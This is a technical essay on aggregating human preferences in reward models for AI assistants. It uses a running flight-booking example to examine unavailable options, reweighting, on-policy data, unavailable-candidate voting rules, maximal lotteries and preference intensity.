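Unanimity can fail even with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for rewards that are polynomials of the features, whatever maximum degree the developer chooses. Three annotators and two features are enough to produce a failure. For degree two, the construction has eight responses. Two annotators care only about the first feature and the third only about the second, and they disagree about every pair except one. In that pair, one response has slightly more of both features, so all three prefer it. The other six responses make the best-fitting polynomial fall as both features rise, so it ranks the unanimous pair in the opposite order. Majority consistency also fails in this example.

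They also prove that unanimity can fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters, and they conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and transformers. In each proof, they fix the size of the reward model first and then build a dataset on which unanimity fails. The proofs therefore don't show how often this happens with ordinary data, and a large enough model could fit any one of these datasets.

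Extra flexibility has another limit, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026). The paper splits the error that looks avoidable in a reward model into two parts: distinctions between responses that the model's features miss, and disagreements that no single score per response can fit. Richer features shrink the first part but can enlarge the second. If the features don't distinguish two responses, the model must predict an even split between them. Richer features may distinguish them but expose a cycle of majority preferences that no scores can reproduce. On datasets of jokes, sushi preferences and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. In the booking example, richer features would reduce B's lead from 0.76 to 0.31, but not eliminate it.

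Hollender and Kraiczy had more success changing the data. In the linear model, the relevant part of a comparison is the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. They prove that training respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction evenly, all the differences have the same length, and at least two annotators have different weights. This also holds for responses that nobody has compared.

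The proof relies on symmetry. With data this even and weights of a fixed length, an annotator's loss depends only on the angle between the trained weights and her own. Suppose the trained weights reverse a preference that everyone shares. Rotating them towards that preference, without changing their length, reduces their angle to every annotator's weights. This lowers everyone's loss, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

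The developer can easily equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before calculating the loss. In the one-annotator example, this brings A and B almost exactly level. But the directions remain uneven, because two of the three comparisons still point towards X. To fix that, the developer may need to weight some comparisons more heavily or collect new ones. Balancing the directions without equalising the lengths isn't enough either, since Hollender and Kraiczy give a case in which unanimity fails because the lengths vary.

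Majority consistency can fail even when the data is perfectly even. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is always desirable, because it would make the weights jump from one group's view to the other's once a group passed 50%. Their positive result therefore wouldn't settle the booking example, where A beats B by 60 to 40 and the only unanimous preference is for X over A.

### Two meanings of "feasible"

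In most of the voting literature, "feasible" describes available options, but Ge and colleagues apply it to rankings. They call a ranking feasible if some set of weights can produce it without ties, so feasibility in their sense depends on the reward model and the responses' features, not on what the assistant can do.

The one-feature model ranks X over B over A if θ is positive and A over B over X if θ is negative. Of the six possible rankings, only these two are feasible. Both rankings that the annotators gave, X over A over B and B over X over A, are infeasible. The ranking X over B over A is feasible even though the assistant can't book a flight, so a guarantee about feasible rankings doesn't ensure that the top response is available.

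*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measures how far a linear reward model is from satisfying unanimity and majority consistency. The measure is the smallest total adjustment to the responses' rewards, called slack, that makes every required gap at least a chosen margin. In the one-feature booking model, a majority prefers X to A, X to B, and A to B. With a margin of 0.1, the best choice is θ = 0.05, which gives A, B and X rewards of 0, 0.05 and 0.1. Lowering B's reward by 0.15 then puts the three in the majority's order with gaps of 0.1, so the total slack is 0.15.

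A proof shows that, for m responses, the total never needs to exceed the margin times m²/4, rounded down, and that some datasets require at least half that much. If the majorities form a cycle, the method sets aside enough majorities to break the cycle but keeps every unanimous preference.

Slack belongs to particular responses, so it can't help score a new one. Nasipuri and colleagues designed a second method that also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong, then discards the slack. They tested it on rankings of AI-written statements by groups of five people, using 500 questions and 2,000 statements. The linear part reversed 1.39% of the majority and unanimous preferences, compared with 17.51% for a linear Bradley–Terry model. For unanimous preferences alone, the rates were 0.44% and 2.24%. These rates come from the comparisons used for fitting, so they don't show how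 well either method handles new responses. The method also treats an unavailable response like any other, so it could reduce errors on comparisons with X by making more on those between A and B.

### Dropping, keeping and weighting

Dropping every comparison with an unavailable response is the only choice that guarantees INFA. In the booking example, this discards 200 of the 300 comparisons, along with any information they contain about tone, accuracy or care. It also doesn't prevent reversals of unanimous preferences, because available responses can cause those too.

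Keeping every comparison makes sense when the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices well and the features can capture the rewards. A developer can also take a middle course and drop only the comparisons in which exactly one response is unavailable. In the linear model, the booking feature cancels out of the difference between two responses that both book the flight. Comparing them can therefore increase the learned reward for confirming the date without increasing the reward for booking.

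A third choice is to give comparisons with X less weight, which affects the fitted rewards in the same way as collecting fewer of them. With independent scores, A leads in the booking example as long as comparisons with X count less than half as much as those between A and B.

Importance weighting is a more systematic version of this. It multiplies a comparison's loss by a factor for each response in it. The factor is the probability that the current system gives the response, divided by the probability that the data collection produced it. For example, a response that makes up a fifth of the data but is given by the system once in a thousand requests gets a factor of 0.005. If the system never gives a response, its factor is zero, so every comparison containing it is effectively dropped.

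*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this idea during training. As the system changes, its responses drift away from those that annotators compared, and the reward model becomes less accurate on the new responses. The paper's analysis shows that standard RLHF may then miss the best policy even with unlimited data. Refitting the reward model after every update would take too much computation, so the method updates the system many times between refits, each of which puts new weights on the comparisons. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes another approach, which keeps adapting the reward model to the system's latest responses. The paper reports faster training and better results on an evaluation dataset.

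Importance weighting can leave little usable data. If 10 comparisons out of 1,000 have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, they carry about as much information as 39 equally weighted comparisons. The weights also depend on what the system writes, which may differ from what it can do. An assistant without a booking tool might often write "I have booked your flight", and a weight based on that sentence's probability would give the false claim more influence. The developer should first set the weight to zero for any action that requires a missing tool.

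### Correcting for near-copies

Near-copies of X cause a separate problem because each one adds more comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy report that *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows how to prevent this by reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss.

The simplest version of the idea divides a response's weight among its copies. In the earlier case with a second booking response, X and its copy each count as half a response, so B gets 80 Borda points and A gets 60, the same as before the copy was added. B still wins, however, because X itself is still counted.

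The developer also needs a reliable way to recognise copies. Two responses may have almost identical wording but book flights on different days, and people would care a great deal about the difference.

### Collecting new comparisons

The most direct remedy is to have people compare responses from the deployed system. For a single common request, about 200 direct comparisons between A and B give an 80% chance of detecting a 60 to 40 split at the usual 5% significance level. Doing this for thousands of requests would be expensive, and the comparisons may become outdated as the system changes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a cheaper compromise, which is to generate one batch of the system's responses before training starts or resumes and mix the resulting comparisons with the existing data.

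A developer can also save money by choosing which pairs to show. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated comparisons among 100 items. Their best method favours pairs whose outcome is hard to predict, and needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. In the booking example, such a method would soon stop pairing X with A, since X always wins, but it would keep pairing X with B, so the developer still has to exclude X. The simulation gave each item one true value, so it didn't test how well the method works when people want different things.

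### Experiments with a model's own outputs and other models' outputs

Several experiments have tested whether comparisons work better when the responses come from the model being trained. Most use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that skips the separate reward model.

Geng and colleagues provide good evidence that other models' responses can work well. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, to prefer the responses of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. This raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it instead on Tülu 3's own preference data, which uses responses from much larger models and judgements from GPT-4o, raised the average to 63.0.

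In a separate test, a Llama model trained to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller Llama model improved its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preferences lowered the average to 63.2. The starting models and benchmarks differed from those in the Qwen experiment, so comparing the two gains doesn't show which source is better.

Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, always treating the larger model's response as better. Gains generally grew with the difference in quality, up to about half a point on a five-point scale. But preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made Tülu worse than before training. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both responses are far better than the model's own, training may teach it to avoid good behaviour in the rejected one. If so,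 training a system on comparisons between two responses it can't produce can sometimes make it worse.

In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) directly compared DPO training on a model's own responses with DPO training on existing responses from other models. They trained three models and used the same preference model to label both sets of responses. The table gives each model's length-adjusted win rate against reference answers and the change in percentage points after training.

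| Model | Win rate before | Change with own responses | Change with other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59% | +9.45 | +3.14 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.12% | +5.58 | +12.65 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on other models' responses | 20.77% | +12.51 | +3.00 |
| Phi-2 | 5.81% | −1.60 | +0.16 |

Zephyr gained more from other models' responses in the first round and from its own in the second. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied examples at first and later benefits more from high-quality ones, which by then it can produce itself. A deployed assistant has usually had a lot of training already, so its own responses are probably the better choice. But all three models are small and old by current standards, and a program supplied the preferences.

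How much a model's own responses help also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that they help mostly on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended tasks, such as creative writing. The booking example is closer to an open-ended task. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports better results with a model's own responses for every method it tested. It also reports that the reward model used to select those responses preferred longer ones, which made the trained models wordier.

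The evidence for reward models is less direct. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tülu 3 starting model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. DPO had raised that average to 60.3, and most decent reward models gave similar results. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different model family than the model being trained, or had learned from different prompts than those used to train that model. Some reward models that did badly had scored high on the benchmark. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of whose responses annotators had compared.

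In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act as judges and used the judges' verdicts as rewards. Judges trained on responses from the model they would later score worked better than judges trained on another model's responses, and better than a larger untrained judge. The judges learned from problems with checkable answers, so the result may not carry over to requests where people disagree.

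None of these experiments removed comparisons on the grounds that the system couldn't take one of the options. They also measured general performance, so a reward model could score well and still rank B above A.

### A procedure for choosing

A developer can start by keeping some comparisons out of training to use as a test. These are direct comparisons between available responses, made by people who know what the assistant can do. The table gives an initial way to treat the other comparisons.

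| Comparisons | First choice | Result that should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses available | Keep | A tool or rule changes and makes one unavailable |
| Both unavailable for the same reason | Keep | The reward model predicts the test comparisons better without them |
| One unavailable, with plenty of comparisons among available responses | Drop | The reward model predicts the test comparisons worse without them |
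| One unavailable, with few comparisons among available responses | Keep at a low weight and collect new ones | The new comparisons contradict the reward model's order |
| Several near-copies of one response | Divide one response's weight among them | People have clear preferences between the copies |
| Responses the system rarely gives | Weight by how often it gives them | A few comparisons carry most of the weight |

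The refitting test shows which available responses change rank, and the test comparisons show which order people prefer. The developer should check common requests separately, because a reward model can improve on average while still ranking an important pair of responses wrongly.

Accuracy on these comparisons isn't enough to choose a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that the most accurate judge on a fixed test doesn't necessarily train the best system. In one experiment, a system trained with a specially trained judge peaked at a rating of 803 but then fell to 501. At the same point in training, a system trained with an off-the-shelf judge was at 542. If the choice of comparisons noticeably changes the reward model, the developer should train a version of the assistant each way and have people compare what the two versions do. If people prefer the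 version trained with the unavailable options, the developer should put those comparisons back, even if the reward model without them was more accurate.

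## Choosing when availability is known only at the moment of decision

Dropping or reweighting comparisons works when the developer knows before training which options the assistant will have, but often the developer doesn't know. A booking tool may work on most days but fail when the airline's system is down, or a safety filter may block the response the assistant was about to give. The developer can't just drop these options from the data, because they are the best ones whenever they are available. But the assistant also needs a good alternative for when they aren't.

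In a simple arrangement, the assistant writes several candidate responses, scores them with the reward model, and uses the highest-scoring one that works. The reward model then acts as a ranking policy, with the same order for every menu. In the booking example, a reward model fitted to all the comparisons ranks X first, then B, then A. When the booking tool fails, the assistant drafts a message to an agent, although 60 of the 100 annotators would prefer instructions.

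### The best fixed ranking

Lu and Boutilier (2010), in *The Unavailable Candidate Model*, study how to choose a fixed ranking when options may drop out later. Their main example is a hiring committee that ranks applicants before it knows who will accept an offer. They give each possible menu S a probability P(S), and they count a voter as dissatisfied if the chosen option isn't her favourite on that menu. If a policy W picks W(S) from menu S, the expected number of dissatisfied voters is

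$$D(W) = \sum_S P(S)\,\big|\{\,i : W(S) \neq \mathrm{top}_i(S)\,\}\big|$$

where top_i(S) is voter i's favourite option on S. In the version they analyse most closely, each option is unavailable with the same probability p, independently of the others.

The best unrestricted policy, meaning one that can treat each menu separately, is a plurality vote on each menu. The choice on one menu doesn't affect dissatisfaction on another, so the policy should leave the fewest people dissatisfied each time. It does this by picking the option with the most first choices among those available.

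The table applies this measure to two rankings in the booking example. Menus with a single option leave no room for disagreement.

| Menu | Probability | Dissatisfied under X, A, B | Dissatisfied under X, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, A and B | (1−p)³ | 40 | 40 |
| X and A | p(1−p)² | 0 | 0 |
| X and B | p(1−p)² | 40 | 40 |
| A and B | p(1−p)² | 40 | 60 |

The ranking X, A, B picks the plurality winner on every menu, so no policy can do better, whatever the probabilities are. The Borda order X, B, A leaves 20p(1−p)² more annotators dissatisfied on average, which is 2.5 at p = 0.5 and never more than about 3. In practice, an assistant can nearly always write instructions or a message, and only the booking tool fails. If it fails 5% of the time, the Borda order leaves one more annotator dissatisfied on average, but all of the extra dissatisfaction occurs when the tool is down.

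A fixed ranking can't always match the results of separate votes on each set of available options. In Lu and Boutilier's example, one voter ranks P over Q over R, another Q over R over P, and a third R over P over Q. P, Q, R is one of the best rankings, but following it when Q is unavailable means choosing P, even though two of the three voters prefer R. Every other ranking also goes against the majority on at least one pair.

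Lu and Boutilier still prefer rankings, for practical reasons. A ranking is short, people can follow it without a computer, and some procedures, such as the system that matches new American doctors with hospitals, require one. They don't argue that choosing from a single ranking is more rational. They leave open how much worse the best ranking can be than separate votes.

### The Kemeny ranking

Finding the best ranking can take a lot of computation, so it helps to know when a familiar rule produces a ranking that is nearly as good. The Kemeny ranking is the one with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings. In the booking example, the ranking X, A, B has 80 disagreements, 40 about X and B and 40 about A and B, while X, B, A has 100. The Kemeny ranking is therefore X, A, B, which is also the best ranking in this example.

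Lu and Boutilier prove that the best ranking is always a Kemeny ranking if p, the probability that each option is unavailable, is close enough to 1. When options are rarely available, a menu with at least two options almost always has exactly two, so only pairwise preferences matter. With three options and a hundred voters, the proof requires each option to be unavailable more than about 99.8% of the time. In simulations with eight options and forty voters, however, the Kemeny ranking left only 0.04% more people dissatisfied than the best ranking at p = 0.9, compared with 4.8% more at p = 0.05.

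The excess can be much larger for some sets of rankings. Suppose 19 voters rank P over Q over R over S, ten rank R over Q over P over S, and ten rank S over Q over P over R. Q beats every other option by a majority, so the Kemeny ranking puts it first. But no voter ranks Q first, so if all four options are available, choosing Q dissatisfies all 39 voters, while choosing P dissatisfies 20. With larger groups in the same pattern and a small p, the ratio approaches two. Lu and Boutilier prove only that it can't exceed 2/(1−p)², which they consider loose for larger values of p.

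They also describe a fast approximation that puts an option first if at least half the voters rank it first. Otherwise, it picks the option that would dissatisfy the fewest voters if placed first. It then deletes that option and repeats to fill the next place. In the booking example, X goes first with 60 first choices. Once X is deleted, A has 60 first choices and goes next. On random votes with p = 0.3 and up to nine options, the average excess was below 0.1%. A developer could use this method to order a fixed list of fallback actions, but it can't score a response that nobody has ranked.

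### What counts as a loss

The example with Q also raises a doubt about the measure, which counts a voter who gets her second choice as just as dissatisfied as one who gets her last. *Preference Aggregation in the Generalised Unavailable Candidate Model* (Grivet Sébert, Maudet and colleagues, 2021) replaces this all-or-nothing count with a loss equal to the gap in rank between the chosen option and the voter's favourite available option. The ex ante version of the loss uses positions in the voter's full ranking, while the ex post version uses positions among the available options only.

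The better option in the booking example depends on which version is used. Suppose X is unavailable and each place in a ranking counts equally. Ex ante, the losses match the gaps in the original Borda count, 80 for instructions (A) and 60 for a message (B), so B is better. Ex post, A and B are one place apart for everybody, so the loss is 40 for A and 60 for B, and A is better.

Grivet Sébert and colleagues prove that when each place counts equally, the Borda order minimises the ex ante loss, however likely each menu is. A developer who accepts this measure doesn't need to estimate how often each tool fails. The reward model's order, X, B, A, is therefore right for a developer who thinks the places between two options matter even when an unavailable option occupies one of them.

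Grivet Sébert and colleagues' argument for the ex ante version is that the value a person gets from an option arguably shouldn't depend on what else is available. The ex post version fits better if the aim is to limit regret, since a person regrets only the better options that the assistant could have taken. They also expect that, under the ex post version, voters who know which options are likely to be available will have less reason to misreport their rankings, but they didn't test this. However, the ex post version is harder to compute. They prove that finding the best ex post ranking is intractable in general when p is close to 1, and they provide an approximation method that works if the possible loss has a fixed limit.

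Even the ex post version doesn't guarantee INFA, because the same ranking still has to be used for every menu. Opinions about X can affect which ranking is the best overall compromise, and so change the order of A and B.

### Checking what is available

An assistant can check several options before deciding, instead of taking the first available one on a list. Checks take time and sometimes cost money. *Robust Winners and Winner Determination Policies under Candidate Uncertainty* (Boutilier, Lang and colleagues, 2012) shows how to make as few checks as possible.

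Suppose four voters rank P over Q over R, three rank Q over R over P, and two rank R over P over Q. P has the most first choices, but the system can't choose P just because P is available. If Q is unavailable and R is available, R beats P by 5 to 4, so the system has to check Q as well. If Q is available, P wins whether or not R is, and the system can stop checking. Boutilier and colleagues call P a robust winner at that point, because further checks can't change the result.

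They represent a checking policy as a tree. Each branch point is an option to check, and the next check depends on the answer. In the booking example, the system checks X and stops if it works. Otherwise it checks A, and it checks B only if A fails too. If each option works 90% of the time, this takes 1.11 checks on average instead of three.

The number of availability checks needed depends on how much voters agree and on the voting rule. Boutilier and colleagues simulated a hundred voters and ten options, each available 90% of the time. When voters had very similar rankings, 1.1 checks were enough on average. When the rankings were random, plurality voting needed an average of 5.4 checks, the Borda rule 3.3, and the Copeland rule 2.2. A quick method that picks the most informative check at each step came within 0.3 checks of the optimum on average.

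This approach assumes that the system can check whether an option is available without committing to it. An assistant can check whether a booking service is online, but it may have to try to buy a ticket to find out whether it can get a particular fare. A fixed ranking works better in the second case, because the assistant can try each option in order and stop at the first success.

### Holding a vote on the actual menu

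Once it is clear which options are available, the system can hold a simulated vote. The developer trains a model of each annotator, and the system uses these models to predict how the annotators would vote on the available options. With the booking tool down, sixty would vote for instructions and forty for the message. Conitzer and colleagues propose this for language models. The system would write many candidate responses to each request, predict how a representative group of people would rate each one, and give the response that wins under a chosen voting rule. Their most radical version would replace fine-tuning on human feedback altogether.

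Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, had already built a similar system for driving dilemmas. They used 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website that asks what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone will die either way. They learned a model of each visitor's preferences and combined these into a single model that predicts, for any set of outcomes, what share of people would give each possible ranking. A voting rule then picks the winner.

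They wanted the system to be stable when the menu shrinks. If f(M) is the set of winners on menu M, stability requires that for any smaller menu M′ contained in M,

$$f(M') = f(M) \cap M' \quad \text{whenever } f(M) \cap M' \text{ is not empty.}$$

If any of the original winners are still available on a smaller menu, those must be its only winners. This condition extends INOA to allow ties. The Borda rule, recalculated on each menu, isn't stable in general, as the earlier recounts showed.

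Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the Borda and Copeland rules are both stable under their summary model. The model gives each outcome a typical utility, and each simulated voter's utility differs from it only by random noise with the same spread for every outcome. The outcome with the highest typical utility then wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats all voters equally and all outcomes equally, and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé extend such results to more voting rules in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022). They see the agreement between rules as an advantage, because a designer defending a decision can cite the good properties of all of them.

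But that agreement comes from the summary. Because the summary gives each outcome one typical utility, it is effectively a reward model, and the vote always follows its fixed ranking. Like any single set of scores, it can't reproduce all three results in the booking data. To guarantee that the sixty outvote the forty when only A and B are available, the developer has to keep the individual models separate. The assistant may then change its answer when an option it wasn't going to choose becomes unavailable.

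### A recent system and its errors

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a working prototype that keeps a separate reward model for each juror. Each model is a weighted mix of a few shared reward functions, so adding a juror means estimating only a few weights. When a request arrives, a language model writes several responses, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks one. Freedman favours instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response ranked first by the fewest models, because adding near-copies of a response doesn't help or harm its rivals.

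The test used simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with six moral values as the shared functions. The estimated models ranked 86% to 91% of response pairs in the same order as the jurors' true preferences. Freedman then had juries of thirty choose answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. In seven of the nine cases where all the jurors came from one century, the four rules usually elected the same response. With mixed juries, they agreed on only one of the three questions. For the marriage question, plurality and instant-runoff voting most often elected one response, while the Borda and Copeland rules most often elected another.

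Prediction errors of this size do only moderate harm if they are independent. Suppose a jury of thirty is drawn at random from a large population that prefers A to B by 60 to 40. Even with perfect models, B would win a majority about 10% of the time through sampling chance. If each model has a 10% chance of getting its juror's preference wrong, that rises to about 14%. A larger jury reduces both figures.

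Shared errors are more serious, since a larger jury doesn't remove them. In the earlier example with a single annotator, comparisons with X led the reward model to rank B above A even though the annotator preferred A. If many jurors' models have that fault, deleting X from the ballot won't correct it. The vote satisfies INFA only if each model's prediction about A and B doesn't depend on what its annotator thought of X. The developer should therefore test each model on direct comparisons between available responses.

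Much of the extra computation goes into generating the candidate responses. In Freedman's design, the shared part of the reward model processes each response only once, and calculating a score for each juror then takes little computation. Consistency is harder to ensure because the system generates new candidates each time. Jurors may therefore vote on different candidates for the same question, and two users who ask it may get different answers.

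### Maximal lotteries

Simulated votes are least satisfactory when majority preferences form a cycle, as in the earlier example with groups of 35, 33 and 32 annotators. Whichever option the assistant picks, about two-thirds of the annotators prefer the same alternative.

A maximal lottery chooses at random instead. Let m(x, y) be the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery that picks each option x with probability p(x) is maximal if

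$$\sum_x p(x)\, m(x, y) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every option } y.$$

On average, no fixed option or other lottery then beats this lottery. In the example, A beats B by a margin of 34, B beats X by 36, and X beats A by 30. With three options in a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery picks A 36% of the time, X 34% and B 30%. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. In the booking example, that option is X when the tool is working and A when it is down.

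Germain Kreweras proposed these lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn did so independently in 1984. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds them efficiently.

The lottery on each menu depends only on people's preferences among the options on that menu, so the rule satisfies INFA. It also satisfies a form of INOA, because removing an option that had no chance of winning doesn't change the other options' probabilities. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) illustrates this with a hundred delegates and four budget proposals, A, B, C and D. The rule gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each and C a probability of 2/3. D has no chance of winning, even though it beats B by 55 to 45, and withdrawing it leaves the other probabilities unchanged.

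Removing an option that had some chance of winning, however, can change the choice among the remaining options. If X becomes unavailable in the cycle above, A's probability rises from 36% to 100% and B's falls from 30% to zero, so a user who got B while X was available would then get A. The guarantee covers the probabilities, not the result of each draw.

Maximal lotteries avoid a dictator because they don't require a single collective ordering of the options. Arrow's theorem assumes such an ordering, but majority cycles make one impossible. Brandl and Brandt let collective preferences cycle and allow mixtures of options, and they show that every menu then has at least one mixture that no other mixture beats. Under their assumptions, maximal lotteries come from the only rule that treats everyone equally, respects unanimity and satisfies Arrow's independence condition.

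One of those assumptions is hard to accept for human feedback. Under it, a person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give her the better result in a head-to-head comparison. Someone who ranks X over A over B must therefore prefer a 51% chance of X and a 49% chance of B to a certain A, even if she finds B dreadful and X only slightly better than A. The rule gets around Arrow's theorem partly by ignoring how strongly people feel. Users also may not accept an answer chosen at random, although language models already choose their words partly at random.

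### Training towards an equilibrium

A maximal lottery is also the solution to a game. Two players each pick a response, and a player scores according to how many people prefer that response to the other player's. The maximal lottery is the equilibrium strategy, the one that does at least as well as any opponent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, a method from 2023, trains a language model to find such a strategy:

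$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; P(\text{a response from } \pi \text{ beats one from } \pi')$$

Here π is the system in training and π′ is its opponent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the solution is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two responses choose either with equal probability. In self-play versions of the method, the system writes several responses, and training rewards each one for its share of wins against the others. The method doesn't need a single score for each response, so it can in principle represent all three majorities in the booking example at once.

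Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared a self-play method with standard RLHF by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour. In the simulated population, two-fifths of people ranked red over green over blue, and the rest ranked blue over red over green. Standard RLHF trained the model to answer red almost every time, but blue when green was left out of the training data. The self-play method led to blue with or without green. When the population's preferences formed a three-way cycle, the self-play method led the model to give each colour about a third of the time, while standard RLHF settled on a single arbitrary colour. The experiment used one-word answers and 2,048 synthetic comparisons, so it demonstrates the theory more than it tests the method on realistic feedback.

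The responses available to the opponent matter as much as those available to the system. Suppose the assistant can't book flights, but the developer trains it against a stronger system that can. As with the earlier fixed reference response, B does better than A against X, so the assistant's safest strategy is B. If the opponent also has only A and B, the safest strategy is A. Self-play avoids this mismatch because both players have the same abilities.

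Training also finds the equilibrium for only one menu, and masking an option afterwards doesn't produce the equilibrium for the smaller menu. In the cycle, an assistant trained on all three options gives A 36% of the time and B 30%. If the software blocks X and rescales the rest, the assistant gives A 55% of the time and B 45%, but the maximal lottery over those two always picks A. To get the right lottery, the developer would have to keep the preference model running after deployment and recalculate the probabilities for the available responses. With 16 candidates, that takes 120 pairwise comparisons per request.

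### When only one tool is unreliable

A developer may not need a vote or a lottery for every request. If only the booking tool can fail, there are two situations to prepare for. The developer can train one reward model on all the comparisons and another on all except those between a booking and something else, then have the software switch to the second when the tool goes down. The assistant would then book the flight on ordinary days and give instructions during an outage, as most annotators would want.

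This works for a few unreliable tools, but ten tools that fail independently would create 1,024 possible combinations of available tools. The developer could prepare separate reward models for the most common failures and use a simulated vote for the others. Either way, the assistant's choice between A and B may depend on whether X is working, so the developer should log which tools were available each time. Otherwise, a reviewer who sees different answers to the same request won't know whether the available tools changed or the system made a mistake.

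## What is lost when preferences over unavailable options are ignored

A developer who leaves X out when the booking tool is down gives the majority what it wants, but treats the 60 to 40 vote as if everyone cared equally about the result. The vote doesn't measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another (preference intensity), but people's rankings of X may partly reveal it.

### How much the sixty would have to like A

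Suppose each annotator's favourite of the three responses is worth 1 to her and her least favourite is worth 0. The forty then value the message (B) at 1 and the instructions (A) at 0. The sixty value B at 0 and A at some number *a* between 0 and 1, because they like A less than a booking (X) but more than B. Averaged over the one hundred annotators, A is worth 0.6*a* and B is worth 0.4, so A is better only if *a* exceeds two-thirds.

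The rankings don't reveal a. Using the Borda rule amounts to assuming that a is one half, because the rule spaces the options evenly.

| How the developer sets the values | Average value of A | Average value of B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale covers X, A and B; a = 0.5, as under Borda | 0.30 | 0.40 | B |
| Scale covers X, A and B; a = 2/3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Equal |
| Scale covers X, A and B; a = 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.40 | A |
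| Scale covers only A and B | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |

In the last row, each annotator's preferred option of the two is worth 1 and the other 0. The unknown a disappears, and the sum is the majority vote. Ignoring X therefore also assumes that everyone's preference between A and B is equally strong.

Both scales have drawbacks. If the scale covers only A and B, someone who barely cares which they get counts as much as someone who cares a lot. If it covers all three options, people who badly want something unavailable lose influence over what they get instead. Suppose the sixty want a booking so much that a falls to 0.1. They may care about the choice between A and B as much as the forty do, but their preference counts for a tenth as much.

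The threshold depends on how values are scaled. *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, by Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, makes each person's values add up to 1 in part of its analysis. On that scale, if the worst option stays at 0 and the forty value X half as much as B, A is better than B only if the sixty value A more than 80% as much as X.

Boutilier and colleagues also justify even spacing. They assume each person's value for each option is an independent random number, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely, and prove that the Borda winner then has the highest expected total value, given the rankings. With three options, a person's first, second and third choices have expected values of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In the booking example, A has an average expected value of 0.40 and B has 0.45, so choosing A would lower the expected value by 0.05 per person.

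If values follow some other distribution that treats the options alike, the best rule gives each place in a ranking points equal to the expected value of an option in that place. For example, if people usually find two of the three responses good and one useless, second place gets nearly as many points as first, and A wins.

Boutilier and colleagues consider such neat distributions unrealistic and suggest learning the points from a sample of people's actual values. For the booking request, the developer needs only the average of a. If answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.25, the developer could estimate that average to within about 0.05 by asking one hundred people who rank X over A over B. The developer would still have to decide that the three-option scale is the fair one.

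### What people's ranking of X reveals

Maskin, an economist at Harvard, argued in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025 that a voting rule should be able to use this kind of information. He accepts the usual reason for Arrow's independence condition, which is to prevent spoilers. In his example, 40% of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump, and 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio. If the candidate with the most first choices wins, Trump wins with 40% even though 60% prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio splits the vote against Trump. Maskin argues that Arrow's condition is stricter than it needs to be to prevent spoilers.

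To show that rankings contain information about intensity, he imagines an observer who knows a person's ranking but has no other way to tell the options apart. Suppose the person's three values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. If she ranks X between B and A, then B and A have the highest and lowest values, so the gap between them is 0.8. If she ranks X first, the gap is 0.5, and if she ranks X last, it is 0.3. The same reasoning works for any three values, so the expected gap between two options is larger when the third lies between them.

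However, Maskin's argument shows only that the gap should be larger for the forty in the booking example, not how much larger. B is better only if the average gap for the forty is more than 1.5 times the average gap for the sixty.

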